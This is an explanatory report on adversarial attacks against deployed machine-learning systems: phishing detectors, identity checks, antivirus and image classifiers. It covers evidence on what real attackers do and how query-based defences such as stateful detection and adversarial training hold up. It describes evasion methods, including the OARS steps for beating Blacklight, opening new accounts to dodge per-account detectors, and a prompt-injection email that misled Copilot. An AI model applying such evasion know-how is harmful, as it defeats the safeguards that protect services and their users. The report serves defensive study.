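These sums assume that nobody corrects the error. An operator who compares several weather services or watches actual demand can adjust before the full cost builds up. Reserve generators can also cover an unexpected shortage, so a wrong forecast doesn't necessarily cause a blackout.

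### How the five decisions compare

The entries on human review describe where a person could intervene, which depends on how each organisation sets up its decision process.

| Decision | What the attacker can change | Feedback | Main constraint | Human review | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading road signs | Signs, posters, clothing and light | Dashboard display, if the attacker has the same type of car | Distance, light, the car's memory and its other controls | A driver may notice, but has little time | Strongest: tests on commercial cars, where DiffSign succeeded in 97% of runs and earlier attacks did much worse, but only for what the car displays or recognises |
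| Approving medical claims | Scans and claim records | Payment or refusal | The claim must agree with other records | A doctor or claims investigator, if the insurer asks one | Moderate for fooling research models, weak for getting false claims paid |
| Checking identity | The face, an uploaded photograph or the whole camera feed | Match or no match | Liveness checks and limited attempts | Possible in doubtful cases | Weak: the mechanism is clear, but the success rates above are invented |
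| Granting credit or stopping fraud | Some entries in an application or payment | Approval or refusal | Entries must be consistent and may need proof | Possible for large or doubtful cases | Indirect: Silva and colleagues tested network intrusion with four features |
| Running a power grid | Meter readings or weather data, after gaining access | Usually little | Readings must balance and look normal | Control room staff can compare sources | Weak for real grids: the balance calculation is exact, but the costs above are invented |

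## What do real attackers do?

Most attackers whose methods are on record used techniques much simpler than estimating a gradient, such as blurring a logo, wearing a wig or replacing the picture from a phone's camera.

In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for such attacks. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. When they presented the work in February 2023, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

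Two keyword searches can't establish much, because the database holds only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and a report could easily describe an evasion without using either search term. So the researchers also examined what attackers had sent to a working detector.

### Phishing pages with blurred logos

A phishing page imitates a real company's website to collect passwords or card numbers. A security company let Apruzzese and colleagues study the logs of its commercial phishing detector, which combines several image classifiers, including one that identifies logos and another that looks for login forms. The detector blocks or allows each page automatically, and human analysts review the pages with the most uncertain scores.

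In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174. Two of the researchers searched these by eye for possible adversarial examples and stopped once they had 100 candidates, after reviewing 4,600 pages. The other 4,500 they reviewed were unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
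| Changing the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurring the logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| Leaving out the company's name | 16 |
| Leaving out the logo | 13 |
| Using a different logo | 12 |
| Stretching the logo | 11 |
| Repeating or overlapping forms and images | 10 |
| Adding a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguising the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to more than 100 because some pages used several tricks. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

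The search could have missed subtler attacks, though. A person looking at screenshots wouldn't notice a change of a few steps in each colour value. The sample also contained only pages with uncertain scores, so it excluded any attack that made the detector score a page as clearly harmless. The paper acknowledges that its evidence can't rule out gradient methods, and says the only way to be sure would be to ask the attacker.

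Accounts differ on whether the tricks worked. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) says the 100 pages bypassed the detector, and calls the 9,000 uncertain cases false negatives, meaning phishing pages that it missed. The original paper says only that the detector was uncertain about them. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, the altered logos fooled the model that compares logos, but other parts of the system flagged the pages. This account is the most specific, and it came from the research group at Norton, where two of the original paper's authors worked. The tricks therefore probably defeated one model but not the whole decision process.

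A phishing page also has to fool a person. Yuan, Hao and colleagues showed 470 people 15 screenshots each. Everyone saw some genuine pages, and half also saw ordinary phishing pages while the other half saw evasive ones. People recognised evasive pages from real attackers more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Among pages the researchers altered themselves, added typos made a page easier to recognise as phishing, but a new background image, extra pictures at the bottom or a visible password made little difference. All the participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual.

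A phisher may still prefer a page with a blurred logo, even if it fools fewer visitors, because it is more likely to get past the detector. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector lets through 10% of ordinary phishing pages and each fools 20% of its visitors. The phisher then succeeds with 2% of the people targeted. If blurring the logo, which takes a minute, gets 40% of pages through but each fools only 12% of visitors, the phisher succeeds with 4.8%.

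*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 12 evasion attacks on 18 phishing detectors to measure the effect of changes that take little effort. The realistic attacks lowered the detectors' performance by 3% to 10%, and some detectors were immune to the most realistic ones. Even a gain of a few percent can be worthwhile for an attacker who sends out phishing pages in bulk.

### What it took to win an evasion contest

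CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) describes a contest in which participants received ten phishing pages and seven detection models. They had to change each page's code so that the models gave it a phishing probability below 0.1, without changing how the page looked in a browser. They could send unlimited queries and saw the probability each time. Each page that got past a model earned a point, and the number of queries decided ties.

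| Place | Points out of 70 | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 |
| 9 (last) | 3 | 110,222 |

Submitting a full set of answers takes 70 queries, so the winners used only 250 for everything else. The winners, from the security company Kaspersky, wrote on Securelist that they had first considered copying the model. They dropped the idea after seeing that the leader had needed only 343 queries, because the usual attacks would have taken too many.

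Instead, they encoded each phishing page as a block of letters and digits, mixed it with Bible verses to make the text look more natural, and added a script that rebuilt the page in the browser. The third-placed contestant hid his encoded pages in a copy of Adobe's homepage, which all seven models had accepted. Both solutions depended on knowing how browsers work. The models read a page's code, whereas a visitor sees what the code produces when it runs.

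The number of queries is a poor measure of the time and effort these attacks take. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winning team of two submitted its last answer on day 42, although it spent some of that time waiting to see what the others would do. The fourth-placed team probably automated its search, so its 9,982 queries may have taken less human effort than the winners' 320. But the last-placed team automated its search without a good idea and achieved very little.

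Research papers rarely count this effort. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included the cost of people's time.

### Why Facebook is harder to probe

The contest gave attackers a score after every attempt, which a spammer on Facebook doesn't get. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers that a spam post has to get past:

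1. **Automation.** Facebook checks whether a program is acting in place of a person.
2. **Access.** It looks for fake accounts, hijacked accounts and stolen access tokens.
3. **Activity.** It compares the account's behaviour with that of normal users, including how fast it acts and whom it contacts.
4. **Application.** It examines the content for nudity, hate speech and other prohibited material.

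The deep learning models that researchers usually attack are mostly in the last layer. An attack that sends thousands of similar images in a short time would probably fail at the first layer, before the attacker got any useful output from the image model.

A blocked spammer doesn't learn which layer was responsible. Facebook may ban the account, remove the post, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait and see. The same post can lead to different responses. The layers also affect each other. For example, Facebook can allow fewer actions from an account that looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block.

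One of the paper's authors worked at Meta, which owns Facebook. The case study explains well why evasion is difficult on Facebook, but it doesn't measure how often spammers succeed.

### Researchers' demonstrations

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue labels each case as an exercise or an incident. Of the first 37 cases, 26 are exercises and 11 are incidents. Five of those incidents were conventional security failures, such as stolen passwords and malicious software packages, and two involved poisoning. Only four were attempts to deceive a deployed model with its input. One is the set of phishing logos, and the other three are attacks on identity checks.

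The best-known evasions of commercial security products are demonstrations by researchers. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber showed how to get malware past Cylance, an antivirus product based on a neural network. The network gave too much weight to certain strings of text associated with harmless programs, so adding those strings to the end of a malicious file could make it look harmless. The method worked on about 85% of the files Skylight tested and on 50% in Cylance's tests, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019).

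Cylance released a fix within three days. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps companies deal with newly discovered flaws, expected that attackers could still find similar tricks. Finding the strings took expertise, but the center warned that unsophisticated attackers could use them, because pasting them into a file didn't require rewriting the malware.

In the same year, researchers at Silent Break Security evaded an email filter made by Proofpoint. The filter left information about its scoring in the emails it processed. The researchers used this to train a copy, studied which words improved an email's score and then got malicious emails past the real filter. This is the substitute attack of Papernot and colleagues, used on a commercial product. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) considers the danger to customers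 low because the researchers hadn't attacked the other parts of Proofpoint's detection system.

### Crimes against identity checks

In the largest fraud among these cases, two people in China replaced a camera feed with fake videos. They bought personal photographs, animated them so that the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, and used the videos to pass the face check of a government tax system in Shanghai. They then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company. MITRE puts the proceeds at $77 million. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* gives 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million, over less than two years. The authorities prosecuted both people.

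The equipment for this kind of fraud is cheap. *The Living Dead Hacking Mobile Face Recognition SDK* (Wang, 2023) lists black-market prices of $5 for a set of identity photographs, $250 for a modified device, and $300 for animation software with video lessons. It also mentions two men who got past a Chinese bank's face check in 2019 and opened 76 fake accounts.

In California, one man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021. He used forged driving licences that paired stolen names with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the same wigs in the selfies he sent to ID.me, the company that checked claimants' identities. The state approved dozens of the claims and paid him at least $3.4 million. A court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud. The face comparison was correct, since the same man was in both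 pictures, but the check failed because it accepted the forged licences.

The last of the three cases is ProKYC, a tool for creating fake identity documents and matching selfie videos. The security company Cato Networks found it on sale to criminals in 2024. MITRE counts this as an incident, but it is better evidence of a market for such attacks than of how often they succeed.

### Hidden instructions

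Seven of the first 37 ATLAS cases are mainly about prompt injection, and all seven are exercises. In one, a demonstration from August 2024, the security company Zenity sent an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot give a user the wrong bank details for a transfer, but nobody lost money.

It is harder to tell whether instructions hidden in real adverts, scientific papers and job applications have worked. Finding one proves that someone tried to influence a model, but an accepted paper or a job interview doesn't prove that the instruction worked, because the author might have succeeded anyway. To find out, the reviewer would have to run the same document through the same model with and without the hidden text, several times if the answers vary. The same test would work for a malicious file containing a message to an AI scanner.

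### Why simple methods are usually enough

Attackers choose the cheapest method that works. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable pattern, not computing an adversarial example. He also asked why his company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks of more common kinds already got past detection.

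Raff and colleagues give other examples of easier methods. A malware author can use a packer, a widely available program that disguises the contents of a file. Someone who has broken into a hospital's computers and wants to change a diagnosis can edit the medical record instead of the scan.

They also offer a simple model of when a company should pay for protection. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and k the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model and that a more robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. Leaving aside the cost of training it, the robust model is worth having if its loss of accuracy is less than

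z = kpA / (1 − p + kp).

If the model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks, and an attack costs the same as an ordinary mistake, the company could accept losing up to 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. If an attack costs ten times as much, it could accept losing up to 8.7 points. At that higher cost, the limit falls to about 0.1 points if only one input in 10,000 is an attack. The right choice depends heavily on p, the share of inputs that are attacks, and the values Raff and colleagues suggest for it are their own judgement.

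### Rare, or rarely seen?

Sophisticated attacks may be rare because criminals don't need them. The phishing pages and identity frauds support this directly, because investigators could see what the attackers had done. Even in the contest, where a query-based attack would have been easy to run, knowledge of web pages was more useful.

The other explanation is that nobody is looking for these attacks. The tax fraud and the unemployment fraud both went on for more than a year, even though they involved large sums of money. One more malicious email getting past a filter may not prompt any investigation. An analyst who finds an evasive file can rarely tell whether its author used an algorithm or a lucky guess. In their 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

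The evidence better supports the first explanation for phishing and identity checks. For malware, credit decisions and content filters, these cases include too few observations of real attackers to choose between the explanations. Much of the evidence is also old, with frauds from 2018 to 2021 and phishing pages from 2022.

A company could learn more by having experts check a random sample of its model's decisions, as Raff and colleagues recommend. If 3,000 randomly chosen decisions included no successful attack, successful attacks would probably make up less than 0.1% of all its decisions. Unlike the phishing study, such a sample would include inputs that the model got wrong with high confidence.

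Attackers can run many black-box attacks without computing gradients. Nasr and colleagues note that an attacker could also run their attack on Magika this way, by trying random changes to a file and keeping the best. A criminal who keeps editing a file until a scanner accepts it is already doing a crude version of this.

Simple methods may not always be enough. Raff and colleagues argue that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest way in. They think governments and banks are most at risk, because their attackers have the most resources or the most to gain.

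### Can AI agents supply the skill?

An AI agent could do much of the work that Berlin called expensive, because that work is mostly writing and testing software. An agent would be well suited to the evasion contest, which had clear rules, unlimited queries and an immediate score. Language models can also help write the attacks themselves, as one did in Birur and colleagues' tests on Jev.

Criminals are already using AI to break into computer systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure among the additions to ATT&CK, its general catalogue of cyberattacks. The breach isn't evidence that criminals use agents to find adversarial examples, and none of the four ATLAS incidents involving deceptive inputs depended on an agent. MITRE's July 2026 advice on testing AI systems suggests using automation to vary and repeat attacks, and people to develop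 attacks for a particular system, though agents may take over some of that development too.

Attackers need more than skill, however. A card fraudster with an agent still needs stolen cards, and the first layer is meant to catch agents that probe Facebook. Agents would help most where attempts are free and nobody is watching. For example, an attacker can install a copy of antivirus software and test altered files on their own computer.

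## Which defences work against an attacker who can only send queries?

Every query to a hosted model passes through its owner's servers, so the owner can see an attacker's attempts. The owner can return less information in each answer, limit the number of queries, compare each query with earlier ones or refuse to answer. All of these measures also affect honest users, so an owner has to weigh how much a defence harms those users against how much it hinders an attacker.

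### Giving less away

The simplest defence is to return a label without a score. In the 2018 tests on Inception-v3, this raised the median number of queries needed for an attack from 11,550 to 2.7 million. DPAttack has since fooled commercial labelling services with about 20 queries and no scores, at least when any wrong label counted as success.

Hiding probability scores helps more where attackers have no good label-only method, as with Jev, unless they can buy their own access to the same model. But developers use these scores to decide which cases a person should check, so hiding them would also remove a safeguard.

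Rounding the scores hides small changes, so the attacker takes larger steps, as in the toy fraud model. An owner can also add random noise to the scores. If the noise differs each time, the attacker can repeat a query and average the answers. Averaging four answers halves the noise, and averaging a hundred cuts it to a tenth. If a given input always gets the same noise, the attacker can average over slightly different inputs instead.

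Delaying answers slows down attacks in which each query depends on the previous answer. With a one-hour delay, a 20-query attack would still take less than a day. Someone copying a logistic regression would wait only an hour, because they can send all the queries at once. Delays that long are also impractical when a customer is waiting for the decision, such as at a checkout.

Limits on the number of queries have a similar weakness. A limit of 1,000 a day would stretch the 2.7-million-query attack to more than seven years, but a 20-query attack would fit within any limit that paying customers would accept. Real limits can also be much higher. Google's image service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute in 2019, according to *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). At that rate, 2.7 million queries take only 25 hours.

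### Models with useless gradients

Gradient masking makes the model's slopes useless to an attacker. If the bank replaced the toy model's score with 1 for "block" and 0 for "pass", the slope would be zero everywhere except at the boundary, where the output jumps. But the limit for the blocked $3,000 payment would still be $125, and an attacker would find it with a series of test payments.

The researchers who fooled MetaMind's digit classifier with a substitute also tested two defences of the time. One was defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's scores instead of plain labels and flattens the slopes around the training examples. The single-step attack mostly failed when it used the distilled network's own gradient, but it worked with the gradient of an ordinary substitute, whose slopes distillation had not flattened.

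The other defence was adversarial training, here on examples with changes of up to 0.15 per pixel. When the attacker used changes of 0.3, the defended network misread 10.12% of the examples made from its own gradient. It misread 38.54% of those made on a substitute, almost four times the rate, although that attack does not require the network's weights.

A black-box attack should never beat a white-box attack against a sound defence, because someone with the weights can run every black-box attack too. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) list this result as one of several signs that a defence is only hiding its gradients. They examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically unusable. They broke six of these completely and the seventh partly.

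The researchers' attacks used the defended models' own weights rather than substitute models. Some defences cleaned each image with a step that had no usable gradient. Against these, the researchers ran the real cleaning step, then computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged. Against defences that altered images at random, they averaged the gradient over many random alterations.

Masking is even less use against label-only attacks, which never need the target's gradient. (Gmail's keyed scrambling is different, because it makes substitutes less useful too.)

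### Spotting a series of similar queries

An attacker who measures slopes or distances usually has to send many nearly identical inputs, which most honest users don't do. Stateful detection looks for series of such inputs.

Chen and colleagues' defence keeps a separate query history for each account. A neural network turns every image into 256 numbers and is trained to give a rotated or brightened copy numbers close to the original's. For each new query, the system finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account.

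On a small image classifier, the unmodified Boundary Attack set off an average of 288 alarms before it succeeded. The most effective attack the researchers could design against their own defence, which used another network to disguise each query, still set off 97. An attacker could avoid the alarms by filling the query history with unrelated images whenever an alarm was about to go off. With a history of 10,000 queries, this would raise the price of one adversarial image from about $20 to about $1,500.

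The researchers set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would raise an alarm, and acknowledged that a real service might need a lower false-alarm rate. Suppose a service receives a million queries a day, of which 100 belong to attacks, and the detector catches all 100. It also flags about 1,000 legitimate queries, so ten out of eleven alarms are false. Cancelling an account after every alarm would drive away many customers.

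Keeping a separate query history for each account also gives attackers a reason to open more accounts. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares each query with those from all accounts. It rounds the image's pixel values, cuts the image into overlapping strips and turns each strip into a hash, a short code that doesn't reveal the strip. A selection of these hashes forms the image's fingerprint. If enough of them match an earlier fingerprint, the service rejects the query but leaves the account open, so an honest customer loses one answer when there is a false alarm.

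Blacklight detected most attacks in tests within two to six queries, and rejecting the detected queries reduced the attackers' success rate to zero. The service clears its stored fingerprints every day or two, but even the fastest attack would have taken about three years if the attacker had kept waiting for a daily reset.

### Learning from the rejections

A rejection tells the attacker that two images were too similar. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this information in a method called OARS:

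1. Send an image and several noisy copies of it, and find the smallest amount of noise that the service usually accepts.
2. Run an existing attack, but measure slopes and distances with changes at least that large.
3. If the service still rejects a query, draw a new random change and try again.

They added this method to six attacks and tested them on four detectors. The unmodified attacks never succeeded against Blacklight. With OARS, their success rates against it ranged from 81% to 99% on the small images of CIFAR-10 and from 38% to 100% on ImageNet. For every detector and dataset, at least one attack reached a 99% success rate. At typical prices, the extra queries cost between less than a dollar and about $18 per image.

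Making Blacklight stricter hurt honest users more than attackers. With a higher threshold, Blacklight rejected 0.9% of ordinary images instead of 0.2%, but every attack tested still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Adding a second detector didn't help much either, since one attack still succeeded on 95% of images.

An attacker can evade Chen and colleagues' detector, which checks each account's query history, simply by opening new accounts. The detector can't raise an alarm until an account has sent about 50 similar queries, so each new account allows about 50 more undetected. HopSkipJump, which uses only labels and targets a chosen class, like the attacks in the original tests, needed 21 accounts. SurFree, which also uses only labels but succeeds with any wrong label, needed three.

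A service could hide its rejections by returning a random label instead. As Feng and colleagues point out, an attacker might then get a wrong label for an unaltered image. If that label triggers the action the attacker wants, the attack succeeds because of the defence.

Attacks that use fewer queries also leave less to detect. Liu and colleagues report that Blacklight detected none of their DPAttack attempts on an ImageNet classifier. This result applies only to a version of DPAttack that adds random noise to each query and is limited to 100 queries. That version fooled the classifier on 41% to 43% of images and ran out of queries on the rest.

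Without the noise, Blacklight caught 76.5% to 78% of the attempts, after an average of 16 to 20 queries. But 22% to 24.5% succeeded after an average of only 11 to 17 queries, and a detector that needs a long series of queries will miss attacks this short.

### Watching how the scores change

Honest users sometimes send similar images too. A security camera, for example, can send almost the same picture all day. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* proposes a way to tell the camera's pictures from an attacker's.

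The detector first groups similar queries, using fingerprints with a secret random element. The random element makes it harder to evade than Blacklight, which the researchers evaded by changing one pixel in each strip just enough to alter the strip's hash. The detector then checks for a trend in the model's scores for the class it gave the first image in the series. Scores tend to follow a trend during an attack because each query depends on earlier answers, while scores for pictures from a fixed camera should vary without one. The service can run this check even if it shows customers only labels.

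The ImageNet tests used 100 series of each kind, with 50 images per series, and the table shows how many series each detector flagged. The tuned version of Blacklight uses settings chosen for the best overall accuracy.

| Series | Blacklight, default | Blacklight, tuned | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 100 | 41 | 100 |
| Different photographs | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| One photograph with random noise | 76 | 0 | 0 |
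| Camera pictures | 96 | 0 | 0 |

These are good results against ordinary attacks, but the detector needs at least 15 similar queries before it can judge the scores. In another test on ImageNet, it took about 45 queries on average to identify an attack, by which time DPAttack may have finished. The detector could also produce false alarms if a camera filmed an approaching car, since the scores might rise steadily.

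The evidence on attackers who adapt is weaker. Two attacks with OARS did not succeed within 50,000 queries, but the researchers ran them only against the fingerprint stage. The same two attacks also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had succeeded on 82% and 98% of images, so this version of OARS may have been less effective than theirs. The researchers did not test attacks that disguise the trend in the scores.

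Stateful detection also can't catch an attacker who uses public models and sends the target no queries, as in the query-free version of VISTA, because there are no queries to compare. It may catch an attacker who trains a substitute on the target's answers, because the usual method creates each new query by slightly changing an old one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes detectors for model copying that rely on this similarity.

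### Training on adversarial examples

A model that is harder to fool would help against transfer as well as queries. Adversarial training tries to produce one, and Athalye and colleagues write its goal as

θ* = argmin_θ E[max_δ ℓ(x + δ, y, θ)], with every entry of δ between −ε and ε.

The loss ℓ measures how wrong a model with weights θ is about an input x whose correct label is y, and E is the average over the training data. The inner part of the formula finds the change δ within the perturbation budget that gives the highest loss. The outer part chooses the weights that make the average of these highest losses as small as possible. In practice, the computer searches for a change to each example that raises the loss, adjusts the weights and repeats. If each search takes ten gradient steps, this needs roughly eleven times as much computing as ordinary training.

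The two defences in the 2018 review that didn't hide their gradients were forms of adversarial training. The better one classified 47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when an attacker who had the model's weights could change each colour value by about 3% of its range, compared with 95% for an ordinary network on unaltered images. Later models have done better than 47%.

This protection causes more mistakes for honest users. Chen and colleagues used a variant that takes its adversarial examples from several other models, and the error rate on unaltered images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. Single-step examples made on another model fooled the network trained this way only 14.4% of the time, compared with 73.8% for an ordinary network, so the attack caused no more errors than the protected network already made on unaltered images.

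The same network did much worse against query-based attacks. With up to 200,000 queries, the Boundary Attack succeeded on 95% of images, though it set off an average of 391 alarms in the researchers' detector. It makes sense to combine the two defences because the training stops most transferred examples and the detector makes long attacks harder to carry out.

Attacks that use few queries also succeed less often against models with adversarial training. Liu and colleagues tested attacks on such models with up to 1,000 queries. HopSkipJump succeeded on 4.5% of CIFAR-10 images and 10.5% of ImageNet images, while the better version of DPAttack succeeded on 22.5% and 50.5%. With the same number of queries, DPAttack had succeeded on up to 97.5% of ImageNet images against an ordinary ResNet-50. The networks differ in design, so adversarial training may not explain the whole gap.

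Training against small changes to every pixel also gives only limited protection against other kinds of change, such as large changes to a few pixels. It is unlikely to help detect a phishing page that hides its text in a script.

### Guarantees within a radius

Certified robustness means a mathematical guarantee that no change within a given radius can alter the decision. The toy fraud model is simple enough to certify by hand. If each feature can change by up to r, then z can fall by at most

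(0.8 + 1.2 + 0.5)r = 2.5r.

The blocked $3,000 payment has z = 2.3, so it stays blocked as long as r is below 0.92. Even a sender who has the weights can't get it through by changing the amount by less than $920 and the account's age by less than 11 months. But the sender can wait an hour, which lowers the number of recent payments by two, a change outside the radius.

Calculating the exact radius for a large neural network usually takes too long. Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee by adding random noise to many copies of the input, classifying each copy and returning the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a noisy copy gets that label with probability p, the label is safe from any change shorter than

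R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58. DPAttack may change all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 5% of their range, which gives a length of 19.4, more than 30 times the radius.

More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes pictures harder to classify. Each decision requires many runs of the model, which makes it slower and more expensive for everyone.

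### The price of a blocked query

An owner can also leave the model as it is and make failed attempts expensive. If a social network suspends accounts that post forbidden pictures, a query that its filter blocks costs much more than one it accepts. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, define the attacker's cost as

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

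where Q_flagged is the number of queries the model classifies as bad, c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one.

In their tests of existing label-only attacks, about half or more of the queries were flagged. RayS needed a median of 328 queries, 244 of them flagged, and HopSkipJump needed 3,591, 1,789 of them flagged. Counting only flagged queries didn't change the ranking of the existing attacks, but the ranking did change once the researchers redesigned some attacks to avoid being flagged.

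The earlier search for the toy model's payment limit shows how this works. Repeatedly halving the range from $0 to $4,096 takes 12 payments, and the bank blocks about half of them. If the limit stays fixed during the search, the sender can instead start with a small payment and raise the amount in equal steps until the bank blocks one, then repeat this within the last step, using smaller increases.

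| Steps | Most payments blocked | Most payments needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | 4,095 |
| $64, then $1 | 2 | 126 |
| $256, then $16, then $1 | 3 | 45 |
| Halving the range | 12 | 12 |

With this approach, the new version of RayS made 2.1 to 2.5 times fewer flagged queries than the original, but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. A redesigned version of OPT, an older attack, also made fewer flagged queries than HopSkipJump, although it needed more queries in total.

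HopSkipJump is harder to adapt, because about half of its random changes land on the wrong side of the boundary. The researchers' adapted version reduced flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and needed 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged ones.

Platforms can also limit unflagged queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the example of X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after roughly five to ten violations. If X allows ten violations and half of the attacker's posts break the rules, an account lasts for about 20 posts. The adapted HopSkipJump can make a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. Those 100 flagged queries would get ten accounts suspended, but sending all the queries in one day would take about 400 accounts because of the daily limit.

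Salmani and colleagues therefore choose each test according to the ratio of the two costs. If a blocked payment costs three times as much as an accepted one, the first test in the example above is a quarter of the way up the range, at $1,024, instead of halfway. In some of their experiments, such methods improved on earlier attacks by up to 40%.

Penalising flagged queries is often better than limiting all queries, because honest users rarely trigger the penalty. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even an attack redesigned to make fewer flagged queries still makes a few hundred, which is enough to alert a defender. The penalty must allow for false alarms, so that nobody loses an account because a filter mistook their holiday photos for pornography.

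### Checks outside the model

Many systems ask a person to review cases in which the model's score falls in an uncertain middle range. An attacker who can change the score can avoid that range, but has more trouble disguising the amount of money at stake. Suppose a review costs $5 and always detects fraud. Reviewing a $3,000 payment is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above 0.17%, while for a $20 payment the chance has to be above 25%. A bank could therefore review the largest payments whatever their scores. It would have to add up each account's recent payments first, or a fraudster could avoid review by splitting a large payment into small ones.

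A second check helps most if it uses different evidence. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of passing each of two checks. If the checks are independent, the chance of passing both is 4%, but if the same inputs pass both, it stays at 20%. Two image classifiers trained on similar data may be closer to the second case, as were the twelve digit-recognition networks that voted together. A check that uses a cardholder's confirmation through the bank's app, a patient's medical file or a second weather service is harder to pass with the same altered input.

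The system also needs a safe action for when the checks disagree or the model doesn't respond. An email service can hold an attachment until a suitable scanner has examined it, and a bank can delay a transfer. A car can't postpone its decision, and braking hard for every doubtful sign would cause accidents, so it may do better to slow down gradually while it checks a map and its other sensors. This step is easy to overlook, and some developers who built applications on Jev and similar models did overlook it.

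Attackers can also exploit the fallback. For example, someone who wants to harm a shop could send it hundreds of suspicious orders to delay the review of real customers' orders. The shop could limit the damage by reviewing orders from established customers first.

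## What would sharing security and machine learning expertise require?

Some of the most effective attacks and defences have combined security with machine learning, including the winning entries in the phishing contest and the keyed defence that researchers tested with help from Gmail's engineers. Surveys suggest that few organisations have people who know both fields.

### What each side lacks

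Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning: Industry Perspectives* (2020). Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees. Twenty-five said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Most of the machine learning engineers, and most of the security staff who respond to incidents, also lacked the skills to do this. Ten organisations relied on ready-made services from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. An organisation that rents its model usually can't retrain it after an attack, so it depends on the supplier for a fix.

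The sample included no start-ups, and 22 of the organisations were in sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and government. Organisations like these ought to be better prepared than most, so the average company was probably less prepared.

Mink and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 practitioners to find out why companies don't defend their models. The paper's title, "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy", quotes one of them. The practitioners had seen little of these attacks or of the tools for testing against them. They found the risk hard to judge, and their employers gave them little reason to spend time on it.

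Security researchers, for their part, often don't know how companies use models. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and found that their view of the threat depended on what they already knew about it. In 2024, Grosse and other colleagues compared the attackers described in research papers with how 271 practitioners used AI at work. Every type of attack in the papers could apply to some real system, but the attackers often had information that outsiders rarely have.

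*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) surveyed 12 professionals and concluded that concern about attacks on models is associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The small sample can make this result hard to interpret. The evidence is a set of p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce a pattern, and they were 0.017 and 0.035 for the two questions about security and 0.056 and 0.101 for the two about machine learning.

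The usual cut-off is 0.05, so a p-value of 0.035 counts as a link and 0.056 does not, although the two are nearly the same. The researchers made six comparisons. A common correction for multiple comparisons lowers the cut-off to about 0.008, and only one result, about privacy, would then pass. Ten of the 12 people had also worked with machine learning, leaving only two for comparison.

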